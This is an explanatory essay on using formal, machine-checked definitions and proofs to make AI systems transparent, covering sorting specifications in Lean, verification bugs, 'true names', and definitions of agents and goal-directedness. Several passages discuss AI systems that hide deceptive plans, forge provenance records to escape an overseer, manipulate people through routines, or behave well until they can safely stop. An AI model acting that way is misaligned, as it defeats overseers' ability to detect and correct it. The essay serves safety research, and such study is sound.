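# Formal and machine-checked definitions of program behaviour as a route to AI transparency

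## What it means to make a notion about a program formal

AI transparency is the degree to which people can find out what an AI system does and why, from its code, its weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) or its internal activity. People who inspect such systems ask whether a program is pursuing a goal, deceiving someone or carrying out a given algorithm, but they mostly ask in ordinary words that have no exact meaning for a program. One line of research tries to define these notions mathematically, where possible in a language that a computer can check, so that people can test or prove claims about a system. The tools come from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program, or a model of it, meets a written specification. The field goes back to a few papers from the 1960s.

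A program's behaviour is what happens when it runs: the output it gives for each input, whether it ever stops, how long it takes, and how much memory it uses. A specification states what the program must or must not do. It usually covers only part of the program's behaviour and leaves open how the program achieves it. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, gives the example of a milk-delivery system. The specification might require one delivery at each store over the shortest total distance, while the program would have to list the steps, such as driving four blocks north, turning right, and stopping at the grocery on the corner. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner as saying that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing it specifies. This means that the programmer changes the program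 if it disagrees with its specification, whereas a description of an existing system is corrected to match the system.

### One notion at three levels

"This function sorts a list" is a notion stated in ordinary prose. *Insertion Sort, Correctly* (2024), a tutorial for a small proof checker, starts from a slightly fuller version, that the function returns a list with the same elements in sorted order. A programmer would know what to do with that, but it leaves open whether the smallest or largest element comes first, and whether a number that occurs twice in the input must occur twice in the output. Fedorin (2026) observes in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that human language often allows several readings. Stating the notion in logic makes the writer pick one.

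Suppose someone defines a sorting function as one whose output is always in order, meaning that no item is larger than the item after it. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies this definition without sorting anything, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

The definition therefore needs a second condition, that the output is a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same items, each the same number of times. Requiring only that every number in either list appear in the other would allow a function to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], losing one of the 3s. The second condition is not enough on its own either, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

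The next level is mathematics on paper. A function $f$ sorts lists of natural numbers if, for every list $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, its output $(y_1, \dots, y_n)$ satisfies $y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$, and some permutation $\pi$ of the positions $1, \dots, n$ gives $y_i = x_{\pi(i)}$ for every $i$. This is precise enough for a mathematician, who will fill in a few details without noticing, such as what the dots stand for, what happens when $n$ is 0, and that the definition never refers to the seventh item of a five-item list.

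A formal definition has to spell out details that a human reader would fill in, because a computer won't supply them. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, gives an example in defining what it means for a list to be in order. The book uses the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), where a function must return something for every input, so "the item at position i" needs an answer even when the list has no such position. The chapter gives three definitions of "in order". Two compare items by position and deal with missing positions in different ways. The third avoids positions and builds ordered lists step by step. The empty list is in order, a one-item list is in order, and putting x in front of an ordered list that begins with y gives an ordered list if x ≤ y. All three definitions describe the same lists, but the third makes proofs much easier.

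Here is the finished notion at the third level, in the language of the proof assistant Lean, slightly shortened from *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course:

```
def CorrectSort (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, Sorted (sort xs) ∧ sort xs ~ xs
```

- `def CorrectSort` introduces a new name, and `:=` separates the name from its meaning.
- `sort : List Nat → List Nat` says that the definition applies to any function, here called `sort`, that takes a list of natural numbers (`Nat` covers 0, 1, 2 and so on) and returns another such list. The colon reads "is a" and the arrow reads "to".
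- `Prop` is short for proposition: "this function is a correct sort" is something to prove or refute.
- `∀ xs : List Nat` reads "for every list `xs` of natural numbers".
- `sort xs` is the output for the input `xs`, and `Sorted (sort xs)` says that this output is in order, smallest first.
- `∧` reads "and".
- `~` reads "is a permutation of".

A statement like this is a formal specification. It is written in a language with exact rules, so a computer can check whether a proof establishes it. Lean checks the chapter's code but not its prose commentary, so it did not catch an error there. The commentary says that a function that always returns the empty list would pass the permutation condition alone, but that function passes only when the input is also empty.

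### Proof assistants, kernels and tests

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks the proofs. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are the best known. A proof about insertion sort, which is roughly how people sort a hand of cards, can serve as an example. The program returns an empty list unchanged. Given a list with first item h and remainder t, it sorts t and then inserts h in front of the first item that is not smaller than h.

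The proof that insertion sort satisfies `CorrectSort` has the same shape as the program. It begins with a lemma: inserting a number into an ordered list in this way gives an ordered list, with the old items plus the new one. The empty list comes out right. And if t comes out right, then so does the list with h in front of t, by the lemma. Anyone can build any list by starting from the empty one and putting items in front, so no list escapes the argument. This is mathematical induction, and it is how a proof of a page or so can cover infinitely many inputs. (Finding such a proof is another matter, and no general method can do it for every program.)

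In practice people seldom write out every step. They use tactics, commands that each run a small program to construct part of the proof. The tactics produce a complete proof in the assistant's basic language, which then goes to the kernel, a small part of the software whose only job is to accept or reject finished proofs. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, as the Lean manual points out. The Rocq manual calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. It lets the assistant grow as complicated as its users like while the part they must trust stays small. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put Lean's kernel at about 8,000 lines of code and class everything outside it as "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same check whether a proof comes from a mathematician or from a language model that is only guessing. Kernels can have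 bugs too, which is one reason programmers have written independent checkers for Lean.

Unlike a proof, a test checks a program only on particular inputs. The textbook chapter from Software Foundations runs its sorting program on the first eleven digits of π and gets the right answer, which shows that the program works on that list but not that it works on the infinitely many others. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra famously said that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

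A failed attempt to prove TimSort correct exposed a bug that extensive testing had missed. TimSort is the standard sorting method in Java, Python and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of machines that use it well into the billions. It divides a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, keeps a stack of their lengths, and merges runs as it goes. The design requires each run to be longer than the next two together, which keeps the stack short, and the programmers reserved memory for the stack on this assumption. But after adding a run, the code checked the requirement only near the top of the stack. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of runs with lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. The code merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then stops because the last three lengths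 meet the requirement, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. With enough violations of this kind, the stack outgrows its memory and the program crashes. The smallest input that crashed the Java version had more than 67 million items.

They then produced a machine-checked proof that a repaired version always finishes without crashing, whatever the input. They did not prove that it sorts. They had planned to prove both halves of the sorting specification, but postponed that work when the bug turned up. A program that leaves the list unchanged would also satisfy the main property they proved.

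### The specification gap and the modelling gap

If the first attempt at a definition, "the output is in order", were written in Lean, it would take about a line to prove that a function returning only empty lists satisfies it. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the statement is true. The problem is the specification gap, the difference between what people mean and what they formally specify. An earlier edition of the Rocq chapter, Princeton's *Insertion Sort*, states that "you can't prove that you have the right specification".

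Smith gives a similar example, in which a program must split a number C into two factors and the specification requires A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C passes. If the specification then rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14 when given 14. Each repair is easy once somebody has thought of the bad program, but thinking of it is hard. `CorrectSort` also allows bad programs, because it doesn't limit running time. A function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one would satisfy it, even though twenty different items have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

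People can narrow the gap without closing it. The Princeton chapter defines "in order" in two different ways and has students prove that the definitions agree, which makes a mistake in either less likely. Freer and Subramanian recommend proving small sanity checks about a definition. Asking whether the empty-list function passes is one such check. They also recommend having someone other than the author read the formal statement before anyone starts on a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, but even the last, meant for proofs from people who may be trying to cheat, assumes that a human got the statement right.

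The modelling gap is the difference between the formal model used in a proof and the real program or world it stands for. In `CorrectSort`, the type `Nat` creates such a gap, because Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, while the ordinary integers of a Java program stop at 2,147,483,647. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug that arose from the same mismatch. In a well-known book, Jon Bentley had proved a binary search program correct and tested it. The program finds the midpoint of a stretch of the list by adding its two end positions and halving the sum. In a list of a billion or so items, the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can represent and wrap round to a negative number, which makes the program fail. The proof missed this because it treated the program's integers as mathematical integers, which have no limit. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's library,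 where it remained for about nine years, and it affects merge sort too.

Work can close this part of the gap. The tool that de Gouw and colleagues used on TimSort offers three models of Java arithmetic. They rejected the one with unlimited integers because a proof using it would have little practical relevance. For several parts of the program they used the model in which integers wrap around on overflow exactly as they do in Java, which made the proofs more tedious.

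The outside world is harder to model than Java. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles on the way because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith argues that a proof about the station's software would probably not have helped, because it would have used the designers' model, which left out the moon. He concludes that computer scientists should say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. This seems right about what a proof establishes, but it is a weaker argument against attempting proofs. Smith himself grants that the attempt often uncovers errors, as it later did with TimSort.

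### Why a neural network is harder

Insertion sort is easy to reason about. A comment in the textbook explains that its `insert` function requires a list already in order. Every step of the proof relies on this division of work between `insert` and the code that calls it.

A neural network is already completely formal as a piece of mathematics. It chains together many simple operations on strings of numbers, and what it does depends on its weights, of which a large language model can have billions or even trillions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). Anyone who has the weights can print them all and calculate the network's response to any input. But a person who looks inside sees only numbers "being multiplied together, again and again", in the words of TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. Developers write the training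 process, and that process sets the weights, which is why Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah and calls such systems "grown more than they are built". Nobody chose the numbers for a purpose, so nobody wrote down what they are for.

Suppose a developer trained a network to sort lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99. The two conditions in `CorrectSort` would still make sense for those lists, since they refer only to inputs and outputs, but they would be hard to prove. There are 10²⁰ such lists, too many to test one by one, and the network has no `insert` function to prove a lemma about. Someone would first have to find out whether the weights contain anything that does the same job. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, is largely a search for such structure.

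Sorting is the easy case because everyone agrees on what it means. Deception and the pursuit of a goal have no agreed definition comparable to `CorrectSort`, either on paper or in Lean. A definition of such a notion may also need to serve a different purpose from a programmer's specification. A definition of what a trained network computes describes something that already exists, so if the network does something else, the definition is wrong.

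## The argument that formal definitions would help people inspect AI systems

Some researchers think that a main obstacle to inspecting AI systems is the lack of exact definitions for notions like deception. Their argument has five steps.

1. To inspect a system for a property, an inspector has to know what would count as having it.
2. People who have only an informal idea of the property look for a proxy, something easier to recognise that usually goes along with it.
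3. A proxy that works in familiar cases can fail in new ones, and it fails more readily when a person or a machine is trying to score well on it.
4. A definition that captures the property itself does not fail in this way, because what the inspector checks is then the same as what the inspector cares about.
5. If the definition is in a formal language, a computer can check a proof that a system satisfies it, and nobody has to rely on a reader's judgement.

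Few people would dispute the first two steps, although researchers sometimes find things in a network that they were not looking for. The claim that proxies fail also has plenty of support. One small example is the function that passes a check for ordered output by always returning the empty list. The fourth step is true almost by definition. The argument's supporters assume that something like deception has a formal definition, and that people would recognise that definition if they found it.

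Mathematics provides good support for the last step. Mathematicians cannot personally verify every result their work depends on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how machine-checked proofs ease this "trust bottleneck", since mathematicians can build on a checked result wherever it appeared. For AI systems, the step requires more than a checked proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof about software depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the system in use. A person still has to judge all of these, even if a machine checks the proof.

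### True names

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, calls a definition that would satisfy the fourth step the "true name" of a concept. He starts from Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it. He illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

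Wentworth applies this to a simple plan for a safe AI, in which people label outcomes good or bad and train the AI to produce the good ones. The labels are a proxy for what people want, and a powerful optimiser could find outcomes that look good to the labellers without being good. The trained system may also learn a goal that happened to match the labels during training. In both cases its behaviour looks fine at first.

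Wentworth defines a true name as "a mathematical formulation which robustly generalizes as intended". He argues that if researchers had the true names of "optimiser" and "goal", they could look inside a trained system and see whether it contained an optimiser with the wrong goal.

Wentworth also describes how to recognise a true name. It should turn up in many different instances of the concept, and people should be able to prove, and confirm by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties they expect. His example is force. The stretch of a spring can be used to measure force, but physicists trust the concept mainly because force equals mass times acceleration in experiment after experiment. They also needed good definitions of mass and acceleration to find that relationship. For the same reason, he says, researchers who try to define human values soon start asking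 what an agent is, or what it means to have a model of the world.

Wentworth grants that people can also succeed without a true name. Markets and reputations led nail makers to produce good nails long before economists had a theory of either, and the one-time pad (encryption with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused) looked secure before anyone could prove it. But other markets and ciphers failed, often disastrously, and he worries that people who rely on luck cannot tell when they no longer have it.

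### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth's example of a true name is mutual information, a concept from information theory. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal ones. An eavesdropper can still recover information with more elaborate statistics. If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information instead, no analysis of the radio signal would have helped.

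A small calculation shows the difference. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the radio signal be Y = X². Correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and here

$$E[XY] - E[X]\,E[Y] = E[X^3] - 0 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 0,$$

because the cubes of −1, 0 and 1 average to zero. An inspector who checks for correlation finds nothing, although X completely determines Y.

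Mutual information compares the probability of each pair of values with the probability it would have if the two signals were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Only three pairs can occur, each with probability 1/3. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each contribute ⅓ log₂(3/2), about 0.195, and (0, 0) contributes ⅓ log₂ 3, about 0.528. The total is 0.918 bits, out of the 1.585 bits needed to specify X. An eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows X, and one who receives a 1 is unsure only of its sign. Mutual information is zero exactly when the signals are independent, so it is positive for any kind of dependence.

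Both quantities are equally precise, and a computer could check either. Wentworth first described a true name as a sufficiently "precise" formulation, but a commenter objected that precision can mean the opposite of generality, and true names seem to be general. Wentworth agreed and changed the word to "robust". The commenter thought this was closer but still not right, since robustness is probably a consequence of having the true name. Similarly, an object with a lot of inertia is hard to push, but "hard to push" does not define inertia. Writing a notion in Lean therefore makes it precise, but precision alone is not enough to support the argument.

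Another commenter found a flaw in the example itself. Suppose the secret is one random bit, the device's electricity use reveals a second random bit, and the radio signal is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The radio signal and the electricity use each have zero mutual information with the secret, but anyone who records both can work out the secret. The engineers would have used the right mathematical concept but applied it to the wrong set of signals, which is another example of the specification gap.

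A further objection was that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. Toss two independent fair coins three times, and both may come up heads, heads, tails. Estimated from those tosses, their mutual information is 0.918 bits, as it happens the same as in the example above, though the true value is zero. Wentworth answered that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. Let $u$ measure what people want and let the proxy $v$ always lie within ε of it. If $x'$ is the best option according to $v$ and $x^*$ is the best according to $u$, then

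$$u(x') \ge v(x') - \varepsilon \ge v(x^*) - \varepsilon \ge u(x^*) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so optimising the proxy costs at most 2ε. Proxies like the number of nails do damage because they stop being even roughly right in new conditions. His critic was not satisfied, because a finite sample does not guarantee a good approximation either. The critic seems right about devices that people can only measure from outside. Engineers who know a device's design can reason from the design, and inspectors of a neural network are partly in that position, since they can read every weight but do not know every input the network will meet.

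### A plan to formalise transparency itself

Lopez (2019), in *Optimization Provenance*, proposed defining both transparency and the things people use it to look for. Lopez developed the Optimization Provenance Agenda with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Its goal was a notion of transparency so strong that any attempted deception would be completely visible.

Lopez calls something legible if a human can look at it and understand it easily and correctly. An optimiser consists of an objective, a world model that predicts the results of decisions, and a process that searches for good decisions. In the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the objective is to maximise the chance of winning. The world model lies partly in a trained network that selects moves and partly in simulated play, and the search process passes the results of simulated games back up a tree of possible moves. Provenance is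 the history of how a thing came to be. Museums trace a painting's provenance to be more confident that it is genuine.

The history matters because training may produce new optimisers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term mesa-optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for cases where a trained model is itself an optimiser, possibly with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Lopez reasons that a plan to deceive must come from some optimiser. An overseer with a legible record of every optimiser in the system, and of what created each one, should therefore find the plan before the system carries it out. This would require legible optimisers, control over when they create new ones, and an overseer who checks every change to the record, since a system might forge the record.

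Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked for toy examples of an optimiser and its provenance, but the discussion contains none. Steven Byrnes raised a harder problem. People say "I'll put some milk in my coffee" without planning to unscrew the top of the jug, because they have packaged the small steps into a routine. A capable system would have to package steps this way millions of times, so an overseer could hardly forbid it. But a routine might include manipulating somebody. The system could then manipulate people without any search, and the record of its optimisers would contain no plan to do so. If Byrnes is right, "a plan that an optimiser produced" is only another proxy for deception.

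Lopez does not claim to have the definitions. The proposal is to describe world models with sheaf semantics, a branch of mathematics, and Lopez leaves open basic questions such as when mesa-optimisers arise. Lopez also concedes that it seems very difficult to produce something legible by a legible process, so people may have to start by trusting a process they do not understand.

### Writing the goal as mathematics

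Orthogonal, a research organisation, went further, arguing that people should write an AI's goal as mathematics before they build the AI. It calls this formal-goal alignment. The goal would have to contain no "human words with unspecified meaning" and lead to desirable actions if given to a computer with unlimited computing power. Researchers would then design a real AI that pursues the same goal well enough. Orthogonal prefers this to finding a concept inside an existing AI and making that concept the AI's goal, because an AI may reorganise its concepts as it learns, and the chosen concept may disappear.

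QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a proposed formal goal for an AI. It is a formula meant to pick out what a particular person would have answered if given a different question, and it leaves the choice of values to that person rather than listing them. If the plan worked, people would know the AI's goal because they had written it, but they would still have to establish that the AI pursued it.

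The formula has to refer to a person in the physical world, and the usual mathematics of rational action doesn't handle that well. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that traditional models treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment, able to model that environment in every detail without needing to reason about itself. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world. Orthogonal did not expect its plan to succeed in most possible futures, perhaps not even in a tenth of them.

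### Between mathematics and science

Work of this kind belongs to agent foundations, the study of what agents are in general. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says the field is not really mathematics, because he wants to understand something real, whereas mathematicians can study any axioms they like. He says it is not really science either, because he works by reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt that he needed an experiment next.

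Altair's example is the theory of computation. The right definition of a computation applied to any machine, whatever its parts. Once people had it, they could answer important questions without building a machine, and they invented the first fully general programming languages before the first fully general computers. Altair believes that researchers likewise already have enough information about agents and lack only an understanding of it.

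An anonymous commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat definition. In the commenter's view, people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that did not. Researchers find out which kind they have through experiments, the commenter wrote, and both humans and current AI models are available to test. Another commenter doubted Altair's claim that Turing's theory was meant to help build better computers, saying it was meant to settle a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident on that point.

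Altair replied that he has no theory to test by experiment yet, after a little over three years of work, but that the whole purpose is to apply one eventually. A commenter on his side listed concepts that began with thinking, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them rigorously against observation. Both sides expect a theory to be tested eventually, but they disagree about how long that can wait.

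Altair also wrote in August 2025 that existing AI models do not display the phenomenon he studies. That claim has become harder to maintain. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof and became much better at building software, especially when working as agents. There are now more cases that a proposed definition of an agent could get wrong.

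### Competing definitions

The AI safety researcher Koen Holtman favours formal definitions. In his experience, they seldom capture everything people meant by the informal term, but they usually expose ambiguities in it, which is often the key to progress. He objects to how other researchers respond to them. When one researcher defines a term such as "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as the first step towards solving a problem, others reply that the definition does not match their own intuitive concept and that the later steps therefore seem irrelevant. The discussion stays on the definition, and the proposed solution gets little attention.

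Holtman wrote this in response to a researcher who had apologised for only loosely describing a "cloud" of possible formal versions of one problem. He advised the researcher to pick one version and see whether it led to a safety mechanism or a better analysis of failures. The exchange that followed was partly about whether "reward hacking" was the right name for an AI that behaves well until it can safely stop doing so.

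Wentworth's account of force partly answers this, because it lets people choose between definitions by asking which one leads to theorems and predictions that hold up, rather than by comparing intuitions. Holtman's advice is similar. Neither helps much while a field has definitions but few results. A proof assistant does not help people choose at all, since it will accept two incompatible definitions under different names.

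### What specification languages can express

Quinn Dougherty wrote *Speedrunning 4 mistakes* after four years of working with proof assistants and several attempts to solve alignment. He warns people who think formal proofs are part of a viable plan about the gap between a specification and the world, which a later section covers. He also argues that no specification language with good enough tools can express what people care about. He had hoped that people who do not trust each other could verify that a network had learned particular concepts, as a step towards verifying that it does not deceive. But he writes that such properties are hard to define rigorously enough for mathematicians, and harder to define rigorously enough for computers. He thinks that with great effort he might produce a language that could keep up with the mechanistic interpretability of 2020.

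Dougherty's claim is mainly a complaint about missing concepts. Lean can state nearly anything a mathematician can define, so someone who can't write "this network does not deceive" in Lean usually lacks the definitions rather than a capable enough language. The claim is still serious for anyone with a deadline, because interpretability researchers keep changing their concepts and formalizing them takes time.

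An engineer who worked on software for autonomous cars replied that people can prove many duller properties, such as that the ordinary code around a neural network does not leak memory, finishes on time, or gives the same outputs as a slower reference version. Dougherty agreed. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), he writes that a good enough logic can capture what people want from pure functions, which only turn inputs into outputs, but that an optimiser could exploit any specification of human values. He no longer tries to prove an AI correct, and treats proofs as one of several layers of defence.

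*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Max Tegmark, a physicist who advocates provably safe AI, describes an automated method that studies a network trained to add numbers and produces Python code for the algorithm it found. His team then used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data. This is a good small example of formal methods serving transparency, because it produces a readable program as well as a proof. Tegmark calls it a toy example. Addition already had a definition, and the proof covers only the extracted program, so somebody must separately establish that the network computes the same thing.

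*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proofs about the weights of larger networks are hopeless, because even a small model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. A supporter replies to similar doubts in the comments under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that people should design systems whose safety they can verify. That may be good advice for new systems, but it does not help an inspector examine a network that is already trained.

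### Proofs that nobody has read

Dougherty's other argument is about the last step, where a machine checks the proof in place of a reader. Suppose an alien sends a one-gigabyte Coq file with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. Even if the file runs successfully, he says, nobody has to believe the hypothesis, because a proof that people do not understand is evidence like any other, and they should weigh it against their doubts. When a commenter asked what could go wrong, Dougherty named bugs in Coq and mistakes in the formal statement. A friend of his suggested sending a thousand lines each to a thousand experts, which he guessed would give two or three times as much assurance as blind trust in the software.

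On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how the Lean community handled it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of such a proof: whether the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is that statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Within a day, the community had confirmed that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026)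 reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the proof.

Dougherty was right that a checked proof is evidence, but the case shows how strong that evidence can be even when nobody has read the proof. Buzzard's questions cover the risks Dougherty named, and only the first requires a person to compare a formal statement with its intended meaning. That comparison was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had long agreed on what it means. A proof that a system does not deceive its users would rely on a new and disputed definition of deception, and readers would have to spend their effort checking that definition. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore advises people to review and test specifications more carefully than ever now that AI writes the proofs.

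The Lean community's checks also do not explain why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and on that view Alpöge's code falls short. An inspector may not need an explanation for some purposes, such as confirming that a system never sends out a password. But transparency also covers why a system behaves as it does, and an inspector could accept a 17-million-line proof about a network and learn nothing about how it works. Dougherty advises against asking a language model to explain the proof, since no kernel has checked the summary.

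## Defining agents, goals, deception and corrigibility

Researchers have proposed mathematical definitions for many of the concepts that inspectors ask about, including deception. Most of these definitions use causal models, which consist of variables and arrows between them. An arrow from "heater" to "room temperature" means that the heater directly affects the temperature. The model predicts the effects of an intervention, which is a change somebody makes from outside, such as forcing the heater on.

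### Agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

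To make this testable, they give each ordinary variable $V$ a partner $\tilde V$, its mechanism, which is the rule that determines $V$ from the variables pointing to it. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. The test looks for arrows between mechanisms. There is an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ if, for some choice of values,

$$P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde W = w,\, Y = y)) \neq P(\tilde V \mid do(\tilde W = w',\, Y = y)).$$

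Here $P$ is probability, $do$ marks an intervention, $w$ and $w'$ are two possible mechanisms for $W$, and $Y$ stands for all the other variables, which the experimenter holds at the values $y$.

In a causal model of a thermostat, let $D$ be whether it switches the heater on, $R$ the room temperature and $U$ the comfort of the people in the room, with arrows $D \to R \to U$. If the mechanism of $R$ changes so that the heater cools the room, the thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Its rule does not change in response, so there is no arrow from $\tilde R$ to $\tilde D$, and the thermostat is not an agent.

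The answer changes if the system includes the thermostat's designers. If they had known that the heater cools, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the graph gains an arrow from $\tilde R$ to $\tilde D$. They would also have chosen another rule for people who like cold rooms, which adds an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. Further interventions show that temperature is only a means, because the designers would stop caring what the heater does if comfort no longer depended on temperature. They would still respond to changes in what makes people comfortable, but only while the switch can affect the room. The algorithm therefore labels $D$ a decision and $U$ the utility that it serves.

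Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram of decisions and utilities under five assumptions:

- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility that the decision can affect, and an agent's decisions do not fall into unconnected groups.
- Agents maximise expected utility under every intervention.
- Agents break ties in a fixed way.
- Only decisions respond to other mechanisms for the sake of an end.
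- Experimenters can install any deterministic mechanism they like.

These assumptions are strong, and an experimenter must also be able to change how the world responds to the system and give the system a chance to detect the change. The theorem shows that the experiments would find perfect optimisers if the system contained any, but not that everything that passes the test is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues' definition counts the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning (training by reward) as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because the policy usually stays fixed after training. This is awkward for an inspector, who may care more about the policy. Language models also have fixed weights, but their answers change when a prompt describes different consequences, so whether they count as agents depends on whether the prompt counts as a change to the world.

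### Goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better someone can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes.) For a single decision the formula comes to

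$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $D$ is its decision, $S$ is what it observes, and $n$ is the number of options. The average over what the system actually does is $\mathbb{E}_\pi$. The policy $\pi_\beta$ models a system that pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably. Of all policies with the same average utility, $\pi_\beta$ is the most random, so using it assumes nothing about the system beyond its level of success. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms for each decision.

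In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model predicts the mouse best when $\beta = \log 2$, which makes the model choose the cheese 80% of the time too. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would give log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

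A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets a high score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure isn't accidental either, and they note that anyone who disagrees can add a minus sign to the score in such cases. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, and it is zero for outcomes that the system can't affect. Easier goals also produce lower scores. In a small grid world with a cliff, optimal policies scored lower as the experimenters enlarged the goal area, because success became weaker evidence of pursuing the goal.

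To calculate MEG, an inspector must be able to run other policies in the same environment, not just record the system's behaviour, and must choose which variables the system might be pursuing. A bad choice can make the score uninformative. For example, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because there is always a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore reveal little. A system may also score low because it pursues a variable the inspector left out.

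MEG alone also can't show whether a system is pursuing a distant result or an intermediate state that leads to it. If all of the system's influence on the result passes through the intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the result. An inspector therefore doesn't have to look far into the future, but needs other methods to identify the system's goal. The interventions in *Discovering Agents* can sometimes identify it.

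*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that even if everyone agrees on what cheese is, the mouse example doesn't settle what counts as wanting it, and that any workable definition must refer to social practices. That may be true of the word "want", but it is less of a problem for an inspector who uses the score only to predict which outcomes a system will steer toward.

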